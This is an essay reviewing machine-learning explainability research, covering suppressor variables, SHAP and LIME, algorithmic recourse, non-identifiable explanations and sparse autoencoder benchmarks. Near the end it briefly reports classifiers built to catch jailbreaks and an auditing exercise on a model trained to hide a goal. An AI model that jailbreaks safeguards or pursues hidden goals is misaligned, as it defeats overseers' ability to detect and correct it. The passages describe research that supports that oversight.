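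Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which simple shapes determine the class, so the correct pixels are known. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) introduced these images in *XAI-TRIS* and found that popular methods often did no better than random scores or edge detectors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes moved around against a background that contained suppressors, edge detectors did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines, and edge detectors failed on the brain scans with artificial lesions that they show. They also tuned the settings of every method to match the known answers. This makes the comparison fair, but people working with real data don't have known answers to tune against. PatternLocal also needs training data near the input and images that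 line up with one another, which medical scans do but ordinary photographs don't.

The criterion has faults of its own. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which two features are independent coin flips and the target is 1 when exactly one is heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the target, so the statistical association property would require a score of zero for both, even though together they determine it.

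PatternLocal runs into this problem in the example Gjølbye and colleagues use to illustrate the method. The label there depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two features each carry one signal plus a shared disturbance, and a third carries only the disturbance. PatternLocal gives the third feature zero, as intended. But each of the first two is also independent of the label when taken by itself, so a method that strictly satisfied the property would give all three zero. PatternLocal correctly gives the first two non-zero scores. Wilming and colleagues had called their definition of importance tentative and asked for one that covers interacting features. A written criterion made it possible to find this gap with a few lines of algebra, a check that doesn't exist for "importance" in general.

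### "It only describes the model"

A defender of LIME or SHAP can reply that the scores describe the model rather than repayment, and that X₂ deserves its score because the model uses local prices. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that scores describing the model and scores describing the data can both be legitimate, depending on the application.

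Chen and colleagues compared two versions of SHAP. One breaks the links between features, so that only features the model uses can get a score, while the other keeps them. For a model that predicted deaths within five years, the version that keeps the links assigned a score to body mass index, which the model never received, because it correlates with features the model did use. On loans from LendingClub, an online lender, they replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the scores came from the version that breaks the links. They then simulated patients' responses to a drug, with 40 out of 1,000 genes determining the response, but here the version that keeps the links identified more of the 40.

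The reply is correct about what most attribution scores measure, but whether it rescues them depends on the use.

It works for a developer who wants to know which columns the model needs. The statistical association property would mislead this developer, because X₂ is unrelated to repayment but deleting it would lower the model's accuracy by ten points.

Counterfactual explanations partly work for recourse. An applicant who only wants the loan needs to know what would change the model's output, and Haufe and colleagues accept that these explanations can show this. They object when people expect the real outcome to change too. Someone who gets the loan by moving to a cheaper town is no more likely to repay it, and a treatment that changes a suppressor variable in intensive care may improve a patient's predicted survival without helping the patient.

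Sometimes changing a feature in the world doesn't even change the model's output. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, X₁ = Y − X₂ and the best model adds the two features together. If someone changes X₂ in the world, X₁ changes by the opposite amount, so the prediction stays the same. Similarly, a loan applicant might move somewhere cheaper, where employers pay correspondingly less. If the applicant had relied on a counterfactual explanation that held income fixed, they would have expected an approval they won't get. The LendingClub experiment could not detect this problem because the researchers changed numbers in a file, not people's circumstances.

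The reply that a score describes the model correctly does not help someone who is checking the model against expert knowledge. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) imagine a case like the one about age and blood pressure, in which a good model uses sex to correct a marker of a disease that is equally common in men and women. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, or that the model is faulty, and would be wrong either way.

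A regulator looking for discrimination has a similar difficulty. If a hiring model puts weight on sex, it may be using sex to predict performance or to remove differences between the sexes from another feature. In the lending example, the model's output is statistically independent of local prices, so approval rates would be the same in cheap and expensive towns, but two people with the same income in different towns can get different decisions. Whether that is acceptable is a legal and moral question, and the regulator can't tell from a weight of −0.71 that it arises.

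Scientists want to learn about the world, so a description of the model is at best a starting point for them. The version of SHAP that keeps the links between features looks more promising, given its result with the genes, but that test left out the hard case, which is suppressors, or features that help a model by cancelling noise. The simulated response was the sum of the 40 genes' effects plus random noise that no other gene could cancel. Wilming and colleagues showed that this version of SHAP also gives suppressors non-zero scores.

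### When the prediction is the mistake

Even a method that used all the relevant data would explain only the model that someone decided to build. Lipton noted that no explanation can give people a decision-maker that understands what a loan is. He therefore wants researchers to ask whether supervised learning can meet a demand before they design an interpretation method for it.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a broader case against systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and base a decision about the person on that prediction. A college uses such a system if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score or uses software that imitates its admissions officers. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports,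 articles and web pages, found 47 such systems, and studied eight closely, including the COMPAS tool used in courts and the lender Upstart.

Explaining the model would do little to address most of their seven objections. For example, Optum sold a program to identify patients with high medical needs, but it predicted healthcare costs, which are a poor stand-in for needs when some people have less access to care. A perfectly accurate account of which features predict costs would leave the choice to predict costs unexamined. Similarly, an explanation of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend will not show that the higher bail set in response can make reoffending more likely. Another tool for the courts drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its risk thresholds led courts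 to detain too many people. Comparing the two rates reveals this mismatch without examining the model.

The other objections are that people's futures are hard to predict, that accuracy differs between groups, that people change their behaviour to suit the system, and that those affected often cannot contest decisions. Explanations help most with the last. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly identified 30,000 parents as welfare fraudsters, often because of incorrect data. Those parents first needed to see the data and have someone correct it.

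Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them. This seems too sweeping for lending. Repayment is close to what a bank wants to know, much closer than healthcare costs are to medical need. Wang and colleagues also mark some of their evidence on the eight systems as partial or circumstantial, and acknowledge that human judgement is noisy and biased and that hand-written rules can be crude.

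Their point about intervention does apply to loans. Other researchers had defended prediction with the example of carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, so a forecast is all you need to decide. Wang and colleagues looked for policy problems like this and found none. A bank that charges a risky borrower more interest makes the loan harder to repay, so its prediction partly brings about what it predicts. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) builds on this kind of criticism and calls for designing and evaluating such systems around interventions instead of isolated predictions. The bank would then need to find out what happens to borrowers under different lending policies, which no explanation of its current model can show.

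### Methods first or foundations first

Researchers put most of their effort into methods, which seems strange if so much depends on the question. Moshkovitz and colleagues, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that the field has reversed the natural order of research. Their main evidence is their survey of 617 papers, in which new methods (77%) far outnumbered formal definitions (11%).

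A survey of 34 people who use or study explanation methods suggests that the problem extends to how people choose and check them. Asked why they had picked a method, 53% said that it was easy to implement or well documented and 47% that it was popular, while only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. When asked about difficulties, 44% said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality, and almost a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

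Neither sample is ideal. The language model that classified the papers labelled half as mainly about models that are interpretable by design and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations, although the position paper's complaint is about post-hoc methods. The 11% also counts only mathematical definitions, so a paper that described its task clearly in words may have been counted as having no definition, even though Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. However, they found a similar pattern in 2025 papers from a leading computer-vision conference and a leading language-processing one, where formal definitions were even rarer.

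The survey is weaker evidence. About 71% of the respondents were academics and only six worked in industry, so we can learn little from it about banks or hospitals. People who liked explanations may also have been more willing to answer. 76% of respondents said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, so the field does not seem to be in crisis. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point to earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

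In their position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider an objection from the history of deep learning. Engineers built neural networks that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete, so perhaps explanation methods will also come before their foundations. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see predictions becoming more accurate. Explainability has no such signal, so more methods will probably add to the confusion.

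This reply is convincing for claims about which features matter. Removal tests are the nearest thing explainability has to an accuracy score, and in the lending example, methods that assign importance to local prices score better on them. The reply is weaker where an explanation serves a task with its own score. If the task is to find faults planted in a model, researchers can count how many each method finds and make progress without a theory of explanation.

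The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask anyone to stop developing methods. They exempt research that studies a model's internals mainly to advance scientific understanding, and they accept that a researcher may start from an application and work back to a definition.

The history of suppressor variables does not fully support either side. Haufe and others described the problem, and a remedy for linear models, in 2014. LIME followed in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and both attribute importance to suppressors. The foundational work already existed, but the developers of these methods did not use it. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat a well-formulated problem as a contribution in its own right. That would encourage more papers like the one from 2014, but it would help only if reviewers also asked the developer of each new method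 which stated problem it solves.

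## Whether a stated purpose makes the question answerable

Even when a developer can name the problem that a method solves, the problem may have several correct answers. The question "Which number, multiplied by itself, gives 4?" is precise, but both 2 and −2 are correct. Similarly, a bank could state exactly what it wants to know about its model, which explanations it will accept and how it will score them, and still find that two quite different explanations get the same top score.

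### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence could, in principle, determine a single value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations. Once someone has chosen the queries, the admissible explanations and the error measure, the task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest average error. People can decide beforehand to ignore some differences between explanations, such as the order in which a list names its columns. If several explanations tie for the lowest average error, measuring the errors more precisely does not make the task identifiable, because the tie would remain even if we knew every error exactly.

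*Dead Salmons* distinguishes two sources of ties. One is **underspecification**, which means that many explanations fit the same data. Suppose that the people in the bank's test file who earn more than £40,000 are exactly the people who are over 30. The rules "approve if income is above £40,000" and "approve if age is above 30" then predict the same decisions. The model may use only income, but the file can't show this. The main remedy *Dead Salmons* suggests is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for instance by favouring simple ones. But a bank that allows only rules about income has assumed the answer. It would learn more by running the model on a 25-year-old who earns £45,000.

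**Overdetermination** means that several mechanisms inside the model would each be enough to produce the behaviour. For example, two separate parts of a network might both detect missed payments, and either could trigger a refusal. In language models, researchers have switched off components that seemed important and found that the behaviour continued because other components compensated. They call this the hydra effect. The main remedy is to investigate the network further, usually by intervening on its parts.

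### Two units that do the same job

*Dead Salmons* includes an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. We can read X = 1 as "this applicant has missed a payment" and an output of 1 as "refuse".

One explanation, "A", is that the output simply follows unit A. Another, "B", is that it follows unit B, and a third, "A or B", is that either unit is enough. This is what each predicts:

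| Test | Network's output | "A" | "B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, with A switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, with B switched off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In normal use, all three explanations are always right. Switching off A rules out "A", which wrongly predicts that the refusal will disappear, and switching off B rules out "B" for the same reason. Only "A or B" passes all four tests.

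These tests help only because we compare the network's output with what each explanation predicted. Neither switch changes the output, so an engineer who judged each unit by the effect of removing it would wrongly conclude that neither unit matters.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. "A" and "B" are equally short, and the units are interchangeable, so no rule that treats the units alike can choose between the two explanations. If applied before anyone switches off a unit, a preference for the shortest explanation would also discard "A or B", the only explanation that passes once units are switched off.

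### Fewer questions leave more answers

An explanation is exact if it answers every query correctly. *Dead Salmons* shows that when several explanations are exact, asking fewer queries cannot reduce them to one. A narrower question may still be easier to answer, as people who want to define explanation by its purpose hope.

Write Z(μ) for the set of exact explanations when the queries are μ, and suppose that Z(μ) is not empty. Now take a larger collection of queries, μ′, that contains everything in μ. Any explanation that answers all of μ′ correctly must also answer all of μ correctly, since those queries are among the ones it got right. So

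if μ ⊆ μ′, then Z(μ′) ⊆ Z(μ).

Removing queries can therefore enlarge the set of exact explanations but never shrink it. With all four tests in the table, only "A or B" is exact. If we drop the test that switches off B, "B" is also exact, and if we then drop the test that switches off A, all three explanations are exact.

The result depends on at least one admissible explanation being exact, and most explanations of large models are only approximate. Suppose we admit only "A" and "B". Each fails one of the four tests, so they tie. If we ask less by dropping the test that switches off B, which is the one "B" fails, then "B" passes the remaining three and becomes the unique answer.

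A stated purpose can also limit which explanations are admissible, and this may legitimately break a tie between equally good ones. The refused applicant's question had a single best answer partly because the bank was willing to send only one of three short rules.

### When the leftover ambiguity is harmless

Perhaps ties between exact explanations don't matter, because they all give the same answers to the chosen queries, and someone who needs only those answers can use any of them. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

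Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe a dispute about a method that finds where a network stores a piece of information. Critics objected that the method might activate pathways the network does not normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. Defenders replied that the method still let people predict and control the network. The two sides had different goals, and according to Méloux and colleagues, stating those goals resolved the dispute.

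The reply is sound if the queries cover everything people will do with the explanation. A bank that only wants to predict refusals can use "A" as safely as "A or B".

It fails when someone makes a claim about the mechanism. "Unit A is what causes the refusals" suggests that they would stop without A, and they would not. Méloux and colleagues list several papers whose wording implies a single mechanism, such as by announcing the discovery of "the circuit" for a task. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out some behaviour.)

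It also fails when the purpose changes. Suppose a new law forbids banks to refuse people over one missed payment. An engineer relies on an explanation that has predicted refusals perfectly for years and deletes unit A, but the refusals continue. The new purpose added a query about the effect of deleting unit A, which the old explanation gets wrong. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one, which would have warned the engineer.

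*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes a similar objection to researchers who judge interpretability only by success on practical test tasks. Passing a test supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other accounts of the model that would also pass but fail in real use. For example, researchers have edited a fact in a language model and seen the edit disappear when someone rephrased the question.

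### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux and colleagues tested how common ties are by training networks small enough for a computer to check almost every candidate explanation. One network learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each.

They tried both main strategies in mechanistic interpretability. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, and then work out which logical operation each unit performs. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

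The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and look for it inside the network. To check a match, researchers run the network on one input, copy some of its activations into a run on another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms on this network, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

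These totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another small network. Many differ only in what a unit would do for a combination of values that never occurs when the network runs normally. If we count operations as the same whenever they agree on every combination that does occur, only six interpretations remain. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, though a network may contain two copies, as units A and B show. Those explanations conflict only if each is meant to describe the only mechanism.

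But that still leaves six, and the differences between them are real. The same unit can mean "the inputs are not both 1" or "neither input is 1", depending on where the researcher draws the line between a high and a low activation.

Large networks are harder to assess because nobody can check every candidate. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

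### Explanations of random networks

Researchers have found that several kinds of method produce convincing explanations of networks with random parameters. Such a method's explanation of a trained network may not show anything the network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised parameters. Another language model labelled each feature it was shown, then used the label to judge which words in a text activated that feature. For the largest model, the labels were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained original. A control that replaced each word with fresh random numbers scored near chance. For the smaller models, the labels were less accurate for the random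 copies than for the trained originals.

The labels for the random networks may well be true. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, so a feature could respond reliably to the word "debt" even in an untrained network. Their accuracy scores did not reflect one difference between the networks. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in the random copies mostly responded to only one or a few words.

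In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the strategy of looking for a proposed algorithm inside a network, which requires a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm. One experiment used the task of identifying the recipient in sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to …". Their translations matched an algorithm for this task to randomly initialised language models with 100% accuracy, and also matched it to small trained models that could not do the task.

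This is an extreme form of underspecification, and the usual remedy is to allow only linear translations, which are too simple to match everything. However, growing evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear translations would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow. They found that simpler translations were enough as training went on, so the complexity needed for a perfect match may itself be informative.

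*Dead Salmons* recommends comparing each result with results from random networks. It demonstrates this with probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the randomised copies.

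Another experiment used probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The numbers that represent each word before a network processes it already explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Someone who compared the probes only with guessing might conclude that the network had learned a map of the world that was largely present in its input. The trained network's last layers still clearly outperformed random ones, so it had learned some geography.

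Comparisons like these show whether training contributed something, but they do not narrow the possible explanations to one. "A" and "A or B" predict the small network's normal behaviour equally well, so they would either both pass or both fail on that measure.

### Saying what the evidence can distinguish

*Causality is Key* proposes that researchers state three things with every claim about a model's internals:

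- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer their question;
- the interventions, meaning the changes to the model that they need to make to measure it;
- the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that their evidence cannot tell apart.

The two-unit network shows why the interventions belong on this list. The explanation that the output copies X directly and both units are irrelevant is false, but it passes all four tests in the table. Switching off both units at once would refute it, because the output would then be 0 even when X is 1. A researcher who has only switched off one unit at a time should therefore keep this explanation in the equivalence class.

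The estimand matters because similar questions can require different evidence. *Causality is Key* sorts such questions using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", with the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Researchers can tell by observation whether some pattern of activations tends to occur when the chatbot refuses. They need an experiment to find out whether changing the pattern changes how often it refuses. An experiment on many requests does not settle the counterfactual question of whether a different pattern would have made the chatbot refuse one particular request that it granted.

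To see how often researchers claim more than they have shown, the same team examined 186 claims in 50 papers. In roughly half, the wording could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported. This does not show that half the claims were wrong, because the team inferred each claim's strength largely from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

Under this proposal, the purpose determines how much ambiguity is acceptable. An engineer who wants to edit one stored fact has to isolate that fact. Someone who wants to make a chatbot more polite may only need to find a group of features that jointly carry politeness, without separating them. *Causality is Key* doesn't specify exactly how much ambiguity each task allows, but suggests experiments to find out.

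Some ambiguity will remain whatever researchers report. For example, if tone and topic always change together across the texts in a dataset, no analysis of that data alone can separate them. But stating this limit also makes clear that texts where only one of them changes would help.

### Recourse

Recourse, the search for the cheapest realistic action that would turn a refusal into an approval, is probably the best-specified narrow problem in the field. A counterfactual explanation solves only part of it, because it gives the applicant a destination, not a route. If x₀ is the applicant's current data and h is the model's decision, it solves

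minimise dist(x, x₀) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀).

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replace the distance between two sets of data with the cost of an action a:

minimise cost(a) subject to h(x<sub>a</sub>) ≠ h(x₀), where x<sub>a</sub> = F<sub>a</sub>(F<sup>−1</sup>(x₀)).

Here F is a set of equations describing how a person's circumstances affect one another. F<sup>−1</sup> infers the personal factors missing from the applicant's data, using the data that is there. F<sub>a</sub> then recalculates everything as it would be if the action were taken.

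In their example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and this applicant's total is $200,000. A counterfactual explanation might be that the bank would have approved the loan with a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

Suppose, however, that people save 30% of their salary, so that savings = 0.3 × salary + u, where u is whatever else affects a person's savings. For this applicant, u is $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. If their salary rises to $85,000, their savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the $25,000 raise given in the counterfactual explanation.

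Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera also used German loan data to test their method on 50 people whom a model had rated as poor credit risks. On average, actions taken from counterfactual explanations required 39% more effort than the actions their method chose for one type of model, and 65% more for another. In calculating these figures, the researchers assumed that the equations they fitted to the data describe how the applicants' circumstances really affect one another.

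That assumption is the weak point. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that nobody can generally guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, whatever data they collect. The exception is an action that affects no other feature.

In a simplified version of their argument, each person has a hidden number u, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. In their current job, people save u thousand pounds. Under one theory, they would also save u thousand in a new job, and under another, they would save 10 − u thousand. Both theories predict the same spread of savings in each job, so even an experiment that assigned jobs at random could not tell them apart.

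If an applicant has no savings, u must be 0. The first theory predicts that the applicant would still have no savings after changing jobs, and the second predicts £10,000. If the bank requires £5,000, changing jobs would meet the requirement only under the second theory. The bank could compare people's savings before and after they change jobs, but this would settle the matter only if their hidden circumstances stayed the same, which is another causal assumption.

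Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues respond by changing the question. One of their methods looks for the easiest action that is likely enough to work for people similar to the applicant. In the example, 6 in 11 people would have at least £5,000 in the new job under both theories. The bank can give the applicant these odds even though it can't tell which theory is true. The method still requires a diagram of which features affect which, and the researchers assume an expert can supply one.

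Even correct advice to an applicant may stop working. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit-card accounts to raise their credit score. This can turn a refusal into an approval without making repayment more likely, as Haufe and colleagues had warned. As more people do it, the model becomes less accurate, and the bank retrains it. Opening accounts and paying off debt may both be correct answers to "what would make this model approve me?", but paying off debt may be the only one that still works after the retraining.

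Avasarala and colleagues want the bank to plan for this when it trains the model. They propose algorithms that look for a scoring rule that would stay the same if the bank retrained it on people who had followed its advice, and they prove that the algorithms find such a rule under certain conditions, including that people do not respond too strongly to the advice. But the bank first has to supply the effect of each action on repayment, which it may not be able to learn from its records of past loans.

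## How interpretability methods have fared on specific tasks

If explanation becomes a well-defined problem once someone states its purpose, we should be able to pick a purpose and measure which methods serve it. Recourse is easier to test than most uses of explanation, because anyone who can run the model can check whether a suggested change would alter its decision. Researchers have tested feature attribution and sparse autoencoders for particular purposes, and in most of these tests a simpler method did as well or better.

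### What SHAP scores can't tell an applicant

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP scores can be no better than guessing for predicting what a model would do if one feature changed a little. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether earning slightly more would raise the model's estimate of their chance of repaying, or a developer whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

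Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction for some comparison group. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

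The idea behind the proof is easiest to see when income is the only feature. Suppose a model gives someone earning £30,000 a 30% chance of repaying, and the average prediction is 60%. Completeness then requires income's score to be −30 points, the difference between the two. Three models could agree on all of this but give different predictions at £33,000: 40%, 20% and 30%. Their averages can still match because their predictions also differ for people who earn far more. The applicant needs to know which model the bank uses, but the score is −30 for all three.

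To state the theorem, suppose someone looks only at the scores and then says whether more income would raise or lower the prediction. Specificity is their chance of being right about the least favourable model in which it would raise the prediction, and sensitivity is the same for models in which it would lower it. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 50% on both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem assumes that the model comes from a rich family of functions, such as neural networks, and that the comparison group includes people whose incomes are not close to the applicant's. It does not apply to linear models.

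People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows are unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' overall survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which might not arise in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attribution scores could show whether to increase or decrease a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method performed close to chance on images.

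The test of direction was somewhat unfair to SHAP because it relied on taking a high score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. This reading would often be wrong even in a linear model that rewards income, because SHAP gives income a negative score for anyone who earns less than average. A more careful reader would consider how the person's income compares with the average. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues point to published work that reads scores this way, and the theorem rules out a reliable reading of any kind for sufficiently flexible models.

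### Just running the model

The bank can find out what the model predicts at £33,000 by entering that figure. Bilodeau and colleagues determined the correct answers for their experiments in the same way, by running each network on 20 altered copies of a case.

They also calculated how many runs it takes to detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature. The method tries random values within the allowed range and checks whether the output changes. It never produces false positives. If the output cannot change faster than the input, and the goal is to detect a change of more than 1% when a feature varies by up to 5%, their formula gives at least a 1 − 0.6<sup>n</sup> chance of success after n runs. Five runs are enough for 92%. For ten features that can all change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a success rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The runs required grow exponentially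 with the number of features, so the method would be impractical for a whole photograph unless researchers knew more about the model.

These results support Krishnan's claim that people can often achieve their goals without interpreting the algorithm. They also support the view that researchers should state a purpose, since nobody could know that a few runs were enough until someone had said what the scores were for.

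Narrowing the question does not always remove the difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose a bank retrains its model and gets two equally accurate versions, one relying mostly on annual income and the other on monthly income. The ranking has to change between versions to be faithful to each, so it cannot be stable. The bank could declare the two features tied, but then the ranking would not be complete.

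### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

Much of the interpretability research on language models focused on sparse autoencoders. We could read one of their labelled features to detect a concept in a text, or turn it up to steer the model towards writing about that concept.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for steering models and detecting concepts, using 500 concepts and two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family. In the steering test, each method pushed the model towards a concept while it responded to ordinary requests. Another language model then gave each response three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score is a kind of average that falls to zero if any mark is zero. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing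 would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

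Difference in means takes 72 texts with the concept and 72 without, and subtracts the second group's average activations from the first's. It beat the autoencoders at both detection and steering. Even counting words, which uses nothing from inside the network, was far better at detection than the autoencoder feature with the matching label. The concepts came from the autoencoders' list of labels, so the test should have suited the autoencoders. Wu and colleagues partly blame the poor results on the labels, which another program wrote and which often describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Using labelled examples to choose a better feature fixed detection but did not improve steering.

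In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found no overall advantage from using autoencoders in conditions where simple methods struggle. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and made them harder by supplying few examples, unbalanced examples, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. With few or unbalanced examples, they chose whichever of five standard kinds of classifier did best on a validation set, then repeated the selection with classifiers built on autoencoder features included. Adding these classifiers brought no improvement on average. In ordinary conditions, they selected an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall performance was slightly worse than with standard classifiers alone. With wrong labels or unfamiliar test data, a standard classifier beat the autoencoder one in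 a direct comparison.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests, a task that matters for safety. They tested classifiers on data that included jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) not seen in training. A simple linear classifier on the network's activations was nearly perfect. Classifiers that used about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

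Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that this was a poor test of autoencoders. Even with the activations split perfectly into meaningful concepts, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not handle new data any better. Marks would count such a failure against interpretability in general, and there was little reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. His objection to the task is reasonable, but one of Smith and colleagues' results does count against autoencoders in particular. A linear classifier also did worse when they trained it on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

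*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that autoencoders miss features. The team built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers had often judged autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, but an autoencoder can evidently do that while finding few of the right features.

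### A partial rebuttal

Steering results have since improved. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that *AxBench*'s results reflected bad labels more than bad features. They ran a Gemma 2 model on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and mostly inactive on others, then kept the 50 best matches. When they turned these features up, the steering scores for several forums were about as good as LoRA's in *AxBench*, though prompting was still better.

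This shows that some autoencoder features do what their labels suggest, which the earlier results had put in doubt. It is weaker evidence that autoencoders are useful for steering. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method could produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for features and tags that matched well and dropped the rest. A developer who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept can't swap it for an easier one. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs posts that people have already tagged, although autoencoders had appealed to researchers largely because they need no labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a controlled form of damage to the model, and consider it more useful for checking labels than for use in products.

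### Finding hidden flaws

In all these tests, researchers knew which concept they wanted to detect or produce. An autoencoder might be more useful to someone who does not yet know what to look for. Smith and colleagues, for example, learned from autoencoder features that the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. Their linear classifier could otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found that simpler methods could expose similar faults in datasets.

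A more demanding test is an audit in which nobody tells the auditors what is wrong. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes one in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Autoencoders helped to extract the goal, but Marks, who worked on the audit, later noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Autoencoders still have a use when auditors have the model but not its training data.

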